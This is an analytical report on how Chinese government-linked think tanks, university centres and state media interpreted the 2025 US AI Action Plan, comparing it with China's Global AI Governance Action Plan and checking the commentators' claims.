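# Chinese think-tank responses to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

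## The two action plans and the Chinese institutions that responded

The White House released its plan for artificial intelligence (AI), *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its declared aim was American dominance in the technology. On 26 July, at a conference in Shanghai, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed international cooperation centred on the United Nations. Over the following year, Chinese research institutes, university centres and state media published their interpretations of the American plan. To judge how fair these interpretations are and how much weight they carry, readers need to know what the plan contains, who wrote about it, and for whom.

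### The American plan

Donald Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, in an executive order that gave advisers 180 days to write it. Companies, universities and civil society groups sent in comments first (Andrews, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025) credits the work to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks signed the text with Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, a policy adviser in the science office, as the main staff drafter. It also says the plan was launched at a summit hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings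 technology investors together with members of Congress, and by *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

The document has 24 numbered pages. The White House (2025) counted more than 90 federal policy actions in it, and the official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, sorts them into three pillars with thirty headings in total. The first pillar, on innovation, calls for less regulation, more AI in government and the armed forces, retraining for workers, and money for research. The second, on infrastructure, mainly calls for faster permits for data centres and chip factories and a larger electricity grid. The third covers diplomacy and security. Each heading has a short argument followed by a list of "recommended policy actions", most of them assigned to a named department. The plan does not change any law by itself.

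Most of the passages that Chinese readers took up come from the third pillar, but the plan's language of dominance begins on the first page. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump about "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military rewards. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the text with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). One of them, Vivek Chilukuri, saw a tension between asking allies to build on American technology and announcing an intention to dominate, when allied governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies.

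That request is the first item of the third pillar. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, proposes selling the whole American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and technical standards to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". It argues that these countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States fails to meet the demand. Joe Biden's administration had instead relied mainly on controlling exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power. Trump withdrew those rules, and Janet Egan, also writing for CNAS, describes the new plan as putting promotion ahead of restriction.

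The AI Action Plan still supports export restrictions, though, and would tighten some of them. It recommends that the Commerce Department explore location checks on advanced chips, to detect any that reach "countries of concern", and work with intelligence officers to find the routes by which chips leak. It also calls for the department to control exports of component sub-systems for chipmaking machines, many of which the United States and its allies left uncontrolled when they restricted the major machines. Under the plan, allies should adopt the American controls and not "backfill", that is, not sell what American companies may no longer sell. If they do backfill, the plan recommends that Washington respond with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

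Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the US AI Action Plan lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, among others. It argues that too many of these bodies' efforts favour burdensome regulation, promote vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that the State and Commerce Departments use the American position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

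The US plan also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, to test leading Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results as appropriate. A separate item has the center look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and compare the capabilities and adoption of those systems with those of American ones. On open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, the plan says America needs "leading open models founded on American values", because such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Caleb Withers of CNAS described the worry behind this passage at the time, writing that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and use.

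The three pillars of the US AI Action Plan mention China in only three places: on the testing of Chinese models, the growth of China's electricity grid, and Chinese influence in international bodies. The passages on chips refer to "adversaries" instead. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that the plan is about winning a race, so it hardly needs to name China as the competitor.

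On the day of the release Trump also signed three executive orders, which do bind federal agencies. The one that matters most for China is Executive Order 14320, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). In it Trump gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up an export programme and defined what a "full-stack" package must contain:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
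- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Groups of companies propose the packages, name the target countries and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. The chosen packages get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Every proposal must also comply with American export controls.

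The second order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers faster environmental reviews, federal land and financial support to large data centres (typically those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand) and to the power and chip projects that supply them. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies only to federal purchases. It allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Its main example of an ideology to exclude is diversity, equity and inclusion.

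### The Chinese plan and its timing

The Chinese plan consists of a preamble and thirteen points. It sets no deadlines or budgets, does not divide the work among ministries, and does not mention the United States. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the English version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" in its preamble. In Chinese policy language, this means something that all countries should be able to use and benefit from. The Chinese original, carried by the news site Huanqiu as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), is slightly more guarded, stating that AI *can* also be such a good (也可以是).

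Six principles follow: AI for good and in the service of people, respect for national sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Sovereignty here means each government sets the rules for its own territory. Webster recognised the principle from earlier Chinese initiatives on cybersecurity and data security. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Iria Puyosa takes the principle as a sign that Beijing wants more state control over AI at home and internationally.

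The Chinese plan's thirteen points cover topics including innovation, industrial use, computing infrastructure, open-source communities, data sharing, energy, standards, the public sector and safety. On safety, the plan proposes assessing risks, managing systems according to their level of risk, and sharing information about threats. The closest the plan comes to mentioning American chip controls is a phrase in the second point about the need to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The eighth point names the International Telecommunication Union as a proper place to set standards. The US plan proposes to counter Chinese influence in several bodies, including that one.

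The last three points of the Chinese plan call for the United Nations to be "the main channel" and support two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. They also call on leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data. Webster gives two reasons for the preference for the UN: every country is a member, and China has a veto as a permanent member of the Security Council. The veto seems to matter less for AI than he suggests, because the panel and the dialogue come under the General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto. China needs the support of developing countries there, and Kenton Thibaut, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, describes years of quiet Chinese work to build it.

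The 2025 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance formally issued the plan. This makes it look like a meeting's outcome, but no other government signed it, and Webster judged that it committed Beijing to nothing specific. It was still a government document, since the conference's ten hosts included the foreign ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the city of Shanghai, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). A year later the planning commission and other departments issued a further action plan on AI cooperation in their own names, as the Shanghai Municipal Government reported in *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference and launched it at the 2026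 conference, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

Observers disagree about whether China timed its plan to answer the American one. Graham Brookie, who heads technology programmes at the Atlantic Council, wrote that the proximity "is no coincidence", but offered no other evidence. Webster thought it probably was a coincidence, and the dates support his view. The organisers had announced the conference dates by 26 June, as China Daily reported in *World AI Conference 2025 to be held on 70,000 sq m* (2025), while the American date followed from the 180-day deadline in Trump's January order, which fell on 22 July. The conference had also produced a governance text the year before, the Shanghai Declaration, and the 2025 plan builds on an initiative that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, as ANSI notes in *China Announces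 Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). On 24 July, after the American release, China's foreign ministry confirmed that Premier Li Qiang would speak at the opening, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier to attend world AI conference, meeting on global AI governance* (2025), but Li had also spoken at the 2024 opening.

Chinese officials almost certainly did not choose the date of their plan in response to the American one, but the title may have been a response. Webster remarked that Beijing does not always use "action plan" and has several other names for such proposals, and wondered whether someone had anticipated the American plan. That would not have been hard, since there had been six months' notice. Commentators in both countries compared the two plans. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that the strategies behind them are converging.

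### Four institutions and their ties to the state

Staff at a Chinese think tank (*zhiku*), like those at a Western one, study policy, advise officials, meet foreigners and write for the public. But nearly all the Chinese institutes with influence on foreign and security policy belong to a ministry, a Communist Party body or a public university. In 2015 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that place think tanks under Party leadership and give them the task of serving the Party's decisions. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the four institutions that matter most here differ in how closely they are tied to government.

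The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the closest to the security services. Foreign specialists have long identified it as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its researchers nevertheless publish under their own names, edit academic journals and receive foreign visitors. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is also a state body, but it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the hosts of the Shanghai conference. CAICT's staff draft technical standards, test products and write white papers on industry, so they would probably consider an American plan's effects on supply chains and markets before its effects on diplomacy.

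The two university centres have more freedom, though both belong to public universities where a Party committee has the final say over the administration. Tsinghua University in Beijing founded its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in 2018 under Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. CISS has held unofficial talks on AI and security with American counterparts, including the Brookings Institution, so its scholars often write knowing that Americans will read them. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance belongs to the Fudan Development Institute, a policy research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its researchers have a direct interest in the Chinese plan. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, their 2026 report by Yao and colleagues, is subtitled "Observations Since the Global AI Governance Action Plan" and carries the name of a forum at that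 year's World AI Conference.

Because of these ties, an author at any of the four institutions risks a good deal by attacking Chinese AI policy in print, so praise for the Chinese plan reveals little about what the author thinks. Analysis of the United States is more revealing because the official line leaves many questions open, such as whether the American plan will work, which faction in Washington wrote it, and how far the two economies will separate. When Chinese scholars differ on these points, they are probably expressing their own views. An institution's tie to a ministry also does not make its researchers' articles statements of policy. A CICIR researcher who comments in a newspaper has presumably stayed within what the institute tolerates, but is not necessarily speaking for the Ministry of State Security.

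The larger limit is that much Chinese policy advice never appears in public. Institutes send officials internal reports (*neican*), and leaders sometimes write instructions in the margins, but outsiders seldom see either. Researchers may well tell a ministry things they would not publish, such as that chip controls hurt more than the public line suggests, or that parts of the American plan deserve copying. The absence of such a point from public texts is therefore poor evidence that nobody raised it, and a published recommendation does not prove that anyone in government read it.

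## First reactions in state media and government-linked institutes

China's foreign ministry responded to the US plan in two sentences that did not name it. On 24 July 2025, the day after the plan's release, an AFP reporter asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about its aim of keeping the United States ahead of China and about Trump's complaint that American technology companies had been building factories in China. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025), Guo replied that all parties should promote AI "for good and for all" and emphasise sharing its dividends over confrontation and competition. He did not address the factories or the plan's recommendations on chips.

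Five days later Shenzhen TV asked Guo about the Shanghai conference. Guo's answer, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025), was much longer and dealt only with China's own proposals. Guo called the planned World AI Cooperation Organization "another international public good contributed by China", using the term a little more broadly than the Chinese plan, which applies it to AI itself.

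Newspapers had more to say about the United States over the next three weeks, as did academics from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some smaller institutes. Researchers at CICIR and CAICT published no known text on the US plan in July or August 2025.

### Liang Zheng's account of the Chinese plan

Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua and vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance, spoke to Global Times on 26 July, the day China released its own plan. Global Times is a nationalist newspaper that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main paper. Huanqiu, the Chinese website of Global Times, carried Liang's comments in a report by Chen Zishuai and Zhang Weilan. Liang's institute is separate from the university's security centre, CISS.

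Liang explained the plan through three connected points: development, open cooperation and effective governance. Development comes first because AI already affects the economy and society, and China wants people to use it fairly and for mutual benefit. Open cooperation covers open-source software at home and joint work with other countries. Liang used "governance" to mean promoting development and ensuring safety, as distinct from supervision (监管). Liang's examples were China's rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content, which Liang described as the first of their kind and the product of small, quick, bottom-up steps.

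Liang then contrasted two Chinese phrases. Many governments say they want "human-centred" AI (以人为本). In the West, according to Liang, this means protecting the individual's privacy and rights. China's approach is "centred on the people" (以人民为中心), a Party phrase that refers to the people as a whole. Liang took it to mean the greatest benefit to society, with individual and collective interests in balance, but did not explain who decides where the balance lies, the main question for a defender of individual rights. Liang's description of the West also fits European law better than the US plan, whose drafters mostly wanted less regulation.

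Liang was conciliatory on relations with the United States. Liang argued that new technologies need large-scale use early on, and that because America leads in advanced models and China has many places to apply them, the two would find the best technical solutions by working together. Such a frank concession of American superiority in models was unusual for the newspaper. But Liang's argument depends on each country continuing to lack what the other has, and both governments were trying to fill their own gaps, the Americans by pushing AI into more industries and the Chinese by supporting stronger models.

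Neither Liang nor the two reporters mentioned the US plan. The report also quoted Lu Xiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who praised the Chinese plan for letting developing countries and small companies take part in AI innovation. In an English version the next day, the same reporters attributed that remark to Liang.

Other articles praised China's proposals in similar terms. China Daily's 28 July editorial, *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025), presented them as the continuation of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative. A 7 August commentary in People's Daily by He Yin (2025), a pen name the paper uses for commentary on foreign affairs, did the same.

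### What the commentators wrote about the US plan

The harshest Chinese-language criticism came in a Global Times editorial published late on 27 July, *“同球共济”为AI治理提供中国方案* (2025), whose title presents global solidarity as China's solution for governing AI. The newspaper accused Washington of zero-sum thinking and of dreaming that it could keep its AI "hegemony" by blocking technology. Its evidence was one measure from the US plan, tighter controls on AI chip sales to China.

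The plan does recommend tighter controls, but American policy that summer was more mixed than the editorial suggested. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* notes that Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. China then discouraged companies from using the chip, alleging that it contained tracking and remote shutdown features.

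Most of the editorial was about China's record abroad. It credited the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models with helping rescuers after the earthquake in Myanmar, where a Chinese–Burmese–English translation system took seven hours to build. It also mentioned the use of Chinese AI on Brazil's power grid and South Africa's railways. The newspaper ended by agreeing with Liang that the two countries have different strengths and much to gain from cooperation.

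Global Times used an expert's comments on the American channel CNBC in two ways. The editorial cited the expert's statement that China wanted to stick to multilateralism while the United States wanted its own camp. *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025), the English report, cited the same expert as an example of Western media forcing a story of rivalry onto China's plan, because the expert had added that "the two camps are now being formed". The newspaper accepted the expert's description of the United States but rejected the implication that China had a camp too.

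The editorial also left out the American offer to sell AI to other countries. The offer did appear in a Global Times news report on the proposed cooperation organization, *总部考虑设在上海,欢迎各国参与筹备,中国倡议建立世界AI合作组织* (Wang and Wen, 2025), which cited Reuters' description of the US plan as a blueprint for greatly expanding AI exports to allies.

On 29 July CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, asked guests whether the two plans might lead to cooperation. In its short summary, *Different AI action plans* (2025), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences rejects zero-sum thinking, while Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen AI Institute sees Washington shifting from treating China as a competitor to treating it as a partner. CGTN gives no reasons for Liu's view, and little in the US plan appears to support it.

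China Daily, the main English-language state newspaper, returned to the subject several times. An unsigned comment of 30 July, *Advocate of ethical and safe use of AI that benefits all* (2025), accused the United States of trying to consolidate its dominance and its hold on technical standards. It described the approaches of "some" developed economies as "beggar-thy-neighbor", meaning that they gain at other countries' expense. As evidence, it cited the Biden administration's worldwide rules on access to AI chips, among other things, without mentioning that Trump had withdrawn them.

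In *Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance*, published on 4 August, Zhang Xi (2025) criticised American strategy without naming the plan. Zhang took much of the argument from others, including a remark by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the United States had "totally ignored" the application of AI. That description of American policy was already doubtful, because the US plan contains measures to speed up adoption.

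Harvey Dzodin, a senior fellow at the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, gave the harshest response. In a China Daily article that the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality reposted as *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), he called the US plan "an irresponsible political diatribe against China". His more serious charge was that selling American technology in full-stack packages while tightening controls on adversaries could split world markets, force countries to choose sides and weaken safety rules.

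The word "diatribe" does not suit a document that rarely mentions China. Dzodin also implied that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton preferred the Chinese plan. Hinton had spoken in Shanghai about the dangers of advanced AI, but Dzodin quoted nothing from him about either plan. The charge about choosing sides is much stronger, because the US plan does call for buyers to join an alliance.

Liang Zheng wrote about the US plan directly on 15 August in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, an English column for the state news agency Xinhua (Liang, 2025). Liang set the two plans "in stark contrast" and listed what the American one calls for: stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, countering particular countries in international bodies, enforcing chip controls more strictly, and getting allies to adopt the same controls. The list is accurate, but it comes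 entirely from the plan's third pillar and omits the export packages and all of the plan's domestic proposals.

Liang relied partly on word counts to characterize the Chinese plan. "Global" appears 20 times, "international" 16 times, and "cooperation" and "exchange" a combined 21 times. This is weak evidence, since any government would use such words in a proposal addressed to other governments, and "global" also appears in the American phrase "global dominance". Liang also described the plan as a joint release with "international partners", although no other government had signed it. The column omitted the July argument that American models and Chinese applications complement each other. Liang may have changed emphasis for foreign readers, or may have had less reason to be conciliatory after reading the US plan.

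### Does the Chinese plan serve other countries better?

Most of the critical articles rely on the same argument, though none sets it out in full. The argument is that the Chinese plan serves other countries better because it offers a good that all countries can share, while the US plan seeks dominance.

The United States does seek dominance in AI, and the White House used that word itself. Western observers made similar complaints. The London think tank Chatham House titled its 29 July comment *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), though it also saw a possible opportunity for countries like Britain in American support for open-source AI. Other countries may therefore still benefit from the plan, even if its aim is American dominance.

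The second premise is harder to assess, because "shared good" covers very different things. An open-weight model comes close to what economists call a public good, since anyone can copy it after its release without leaving less for others. Computing power is different, because a chip that one company is using is not available to another. China was itself short of advanced chips, and Just Security reports that DeepSeek delayed a model after struggling to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. China could therefore share models far more easily than the hardware that poorer countries would need to train their own. The Chinese plan also offered help with infrastructure but committed no money to it.

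Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, raised the further difficulty that the two documents serve different purposes. His *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (2025) describes the Chinese plan as "a charm offensive" written for foreign readers, while China's strategy for winning the competition is in other documents. One is the 2017 national AI plan, which aims to make China the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030 (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Comparing the US plan with China's diplomatic proposal therefore makes the two governments look more different than they are. Zhang Xi's own article, for example, rejects a race for dominance but then reports with approval that "AI Plus", a Chinese programme for spreading AI through the economy, will make the country's AI industry more competitive worldwide.

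Mok also argued that moving standards and governance into the United Nations system, as China proposed, would give control to governments and leave companies and civil society with little or none. Many governments might welcome that, but their citizens would not necessarily benefit. The United States had not given up on UN bodies altogether. Rubio endorsed the American head of the International Telecommunication Union for a second term a year before the other governments were due to vote.

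The most developed objection is that the two countries are doing much the same thing. In the Just Security analysis *The AI Action Plans*, the case for convergence has three parts:

- **Adoption at home.** Washington wants to test AI under lighter rules in sectors such as health care, and Beijing wants the same kind of spread through AI Plus.
- **Open models and exports.** Both governments promote open models abroad and support exports, the Americans through their development finance agency and the Chinese partly through the new cooperation organization.
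- **Safety.** Both treat it as a real concern that comes after growth. The US plan is the more detailed of the two on the risks of the most advanced models, which counts against Dzodin's charge about safety.

The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump’s New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) also found similarities to China's approach in the American strategy. If this is right, the contrast between dominance and a shared good describes what the two governments say better than what they do.

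The Chinese commentators still have a good reply, because plans with similar aims can offer different terms. Just Security itself notes that Washington intends to favour countries that join its alliance and adopt its export controls, and the US plan backs those controls with the threat of tariffs. The Chinese plan asks for nothing comparable. A user in Kenya or Indonesia can also keep and modify a copy of a Chinese open-weight model even if relations with Beijing later deteriorate, while a customer that rents American cloud services has no such protection. These points support Dzodin's warning about choosing sides, even if Beijing's motives are as competitive as Washington's.

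This reply works best for countries that mainly want cheap, adaptable models and freedom to deal with both powers. A country that wants the most advanced chips may do better to accept the American conditions, since China has few such chips to offer. Chinese developers must also vet their models for political content, and the models do not answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

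Chinese terms could also become stricter. *Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (2025), a China Daily article that CCPIT, the state trade-promotion council, reposted on 12 August, described a possible global AI body whose standards and certificates American companies might have to accept to reach foreign markets. This would give power to whoever led the body. The article also raised the question, unusual in the Chinese press, of whether the proposal would "remain primarily symbolic".

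By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, had signed an agreement with China to establish the organization, and Xi had promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years. That is 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, a real but small contribution. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the magazine that the body could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation with allies on AI supply chains. His view is close to the two-camp picture that Global Times had rejected a year earlier.

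## Tsinghua and Tongji scholars on the plan's authors and its aims towards China

Most Chinese commentary in July and August 2025 was about which of the two plans served other countries better. Two academic texts from that autumn discuss who shaped the US plan and what those people wanted to do about China. Xiao Qian of CISS addressed the first question in a short article in English, and Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai addressed both in a long journal paper. All three assign much of the responsibility for the plan to the tech right, a loose group of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and light regulation.

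### Xiao Qian on the tech right's programme

CISS posted *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025) on 10 September 2025, and the article also ran on the website China-US Focus. Xiao begins with the continuity between Biden and Trump, who both saw AI as vital to security and the economy and wanted America to stay ahead. In her view they differ on how to do it, and she describes Trump's approach as relying on deregulation, data centres, American-made chips, and the use of AI in industry and the armed forces.

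Xiao overstates her main claim about deregulation. She writes that the plan ties federal funds directly to how lenient a state's rules are, which would penalise states with strict AI laws. The text in AGORA covers only discretionary programmes related to AI. Agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The drafters also wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". A strict state might therefore lose some AI grants, but the plan does not threaten its other federal money. Xiao is still right that the plan presses states to loosen their rules, so the error does little harm to her argument.

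Her article is about Trump's AI policy as a whole, and most of her evidence on data centres and chips comes from outside the plan. She cites the $500 billion that companies promised for the Stargate data-centre project, Trump's May order to quadruple nuclear output over 25 years, and his August announcement of a 100 per cent tariff on imported chips. The plan's section on chip manufacturing has only two recommendations, about running the existing subsidy programme and bringing AI tools into chipmaking.

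Xiao is more careful about industry. She reports that the plan says slow adoption in large organisations is what holds AI back, and that it proposes remedies such as a "try-first" culture and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under relaxed rules. This account is fairer than the one in China Daily a month earlier.

The military measures Xiao lists are a virtual proving ground, AI teaching at military colleges, and agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a major conflict. The plan asks the department to keep refining its "Responsible AI and Generative AI Frameworks", but her paraphrase oddly drops the word "responsible", which makes the plan look a little less cautious.

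Xiao concludes that Trump's AI policy reflects the tech right's core principles. Technology executives and investors have taken government posts, among them Sacks, Kratsios (from the AI company Scale AI) and Darío Gil of IBM, while Elon Musk and others advised informally. The plan's core ideas also match the tech right's long-standing goals of fewer regulatory obstacles, no diversity requirements and "permissionless innovation", under which companies can launch a technology without first asking a regulator and governments deal with harms as they appear.

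American supporters of the policy use the same vocabulary. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as "permissionless innovation-oriented". Sacks's role in the drafting is also undisputed. The thesis explains the plan's first pillar well.

The thesis explains the rest less well. A libertarian movement would not normally ask for a 100 per cent tariff, and Xiao herself describes the infrastructure drive as partly "state-led industrial policy". Export controls make sales abroad subject to government permission. The plan would also introduce a domestic rule requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The drafters wanted enforcement because they did not trust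 voluntary promises. The government controls on AI models that returned in 2026 fit the thesis even less well.

Hine and Floridi (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Winning the AI Race?*. They argue that the plan mostly continues the strategy of several earlier administrations. They see the culture war as the new element, such as the demand for "ideologically neutral" AI, and attribute it to current Republican priorities. Xiao agrees that the goals have stayed the same. They disagree over whether the new parts came from Silicon Valley or the Republican Party, and Xiao's evidence cannot settle this because both groups disliked diversity rules and Biden's regulations.

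The two groups did not agree on everything. In *Maga vs AI*, published by the R Street Institute, senior fellow Adam Thierer described growing hostility to the technology industry on the American right, including among conservatives who doubt that innovation is good at all. Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws weeks before the plan appeared, and Thierer was commenting on that defeat. The defeat may be why the plan's passage on state laws is so hedged, in which case the tech right did not get everything it wanted.

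Other Chinese scholars define the tech right more broadly. In *The Tech Right and the Transformation of U.S. Technology Security Strategy*, Cai Cuihong and Li Yuhua of Fudan (2025) describe a loose coalition of unconventional Silicon Valley elites, venture capitalists and technocratic entrepreneurs. In *The Tech Right and Adjustment of the Trump 2.0 Administration's AI Policy*, published in the journal International Forum (国际论坛), Zhang Chengxin (2026) treats it as an elite that controls technology finance, a belief system that combines libertarianism with accelerationism and technological expansion, and an interest group around the "PayPal Mafia", former colleagues at the payments company who include Sacks, Musk and Peter Thiel.

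Zhang's version better explains the tariffs and subsidies, since an interest group can advocate free markets and still welcome government contracts. But it is also harder to disprove, because almost any policy fits if the tech right is treated as an ideology when Washington deregulates and as a business lobby when Washington spends.

Xiao does not discuss China or the Chinese plan in her article, and she barely touches the US plan's third pillar. In August, Liang Zheng, also at Tsinghua, had listed only items from that pillar. Xiao may have left China out because Americans were a large part of her audience, or because others had covered it. A Chinese official would want to know whether these investors are easier to deal with than Biden's advisers were, but Xiao gives only a hint, remarking that Thiel has promoted both military AI and technology exports.

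### Lu and Cai's three causes

*Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) appeared in the October issue of Pacific Journal (太平洋学报), a Chinese academic journal. Lu is a professor of international relations at Tongji, and Cai Yue is a doctoral student there. The journal received the paper on 8 July, two weeks before the US plan was released, and lists a revision on 18 September. Lu and Cai kept adding to it after that, since they discuss a US rule of 29 September. They mention the plan in only a few places, mostly to support an argument about Trump's policy in general.

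Lu and Cai trace the change in American policy to three causes. First, companies were spending enormous sums on generative AI without knowing whether they would earn them back, because the models still had limited use in medicine, manufacturing and education. Second, early regulation might have stifled progress, so the administration loosened the rules. Third, rising electricity demand also encouraged the change, and they cite a forecast that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 per cent of American power by 2028.

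This cause is plausible but weakly supported. The models the scholars name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, already had successors when the paper came out. The plan's drafters also expressed no doubt about returns, and blamed slow adoption on distrust, complicated rules and a lack of standards.

Lu and Cai also overstate the plan's interest in nuclear power. They write that it gives nuclear energy strategic priority and makes small modular reactors the main power source for future data centres. The plan mentions nuclear fission only once, as an example of a new energy source alongside geothermal power and fusion, and does not mention small modular reactors. Xiao correctly placed the nuclear expansion in a separate order. The mistake hardly affects the broader point, because energy takes up a large part of the plan's second pillar.

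Lu and Cai identify the tech right as the second cause. They say Sacks and his allies persuaded the government that only an end to "ethical bureaucratism" could secure America's absolute advantage. They name Sacks, Kratsios and Mike Waltz as the tech-right figures behind the plan, but Waltz had left his post as Trump's national security adviser in May 2025, and Rubio signed the plan. The error matters because neither Waltz nor Rubio came from Silicon Valley. The third signature came from the foreign-policy side of the administration, which had its own reasons for wanting tough measures against China.

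They also support this cause with two quotations from Vance's Paris speech. One is genuine. In the transcript at Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance says that the future of AI will not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The other has him calling algorithm barriers the last dyke of the free world (算法壁垒就是自由世界的最后堤坝). Nothing like it appears in that transcript or in the complete version that lmmx posted online, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). Vance did combine deregulation with a promise to keep American chips and AI from hostile governments, so the passage's point holds without the quotation. But the false line makes him sound more absolute than he was, since he added near the end that safety concerns still had some importance.

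China's progress is the third cause. Lu and Cai argue that Chinese companies narrowed America's lead by using open-source models and little computing power. They also cite pressure from the European Union's AI law, British safety testing, Indian subsidies and Gulf investment in data centres. The plan supports their argument, because its concern that open models could become global standards makes little sense without strong foreign competitors. This is the main advantage of their account over Xiao's, since appointments in Washington can explain why the government deregulated but not why it felt so much urgency about a rival.

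Unlike Xiao, Lu and Cai also notice that, despite the speeches, two 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office kept a framework for managing the risks of AI in government. They conclude that the administration wanted an absolute competitive advantage but still needed some control of risk.

### Three pillars and their evidence

Lu and Cai find three kinds of reasoning behind Trump's policy: a market logic of innovation and minimal regulation, an economic nationalism that brings production home, and a geopolitical logic that treats computing power and data as means of deterrence. They call these the "three pillars", which are different from the three pillars of the US plan itself.

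The pillars support each other but also conflict, because markets work best when they are open, while nationalism calls for protection and security calls for control. Lu and Cai expect the policy to succeed only if the administration can balance the three. This helps explain the US plan, whose drafters wanted to sell American chips to as many countries as possible, make them at home and keep them away from adversaries.

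The evidence for the second pillar contains the paper's most serious error. Lu and Cai write that in February 2024 the Trump administration tightened the Buy American rules, required at least 75 per cent domestic content in AI software and specialised chips, and had the budget office audit compliance every quarter. Biden was president then. The source they cite, Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Final DFARS Rule Implementing Increased Buy American Restrictions* (2024), describes a general rule for defence purchases. The rule set the domestic content threshold at 65 per cent, rising to 75 per cent only in 2029, and counted components from certain partner countries as domestic. The article mentions neither AI software nor quarterly audits. The policy goes back to an order Biden signed in January 2021, according to Blank Rome's *DoD Finalizes Rule Concerning Domestic Content Preference*.

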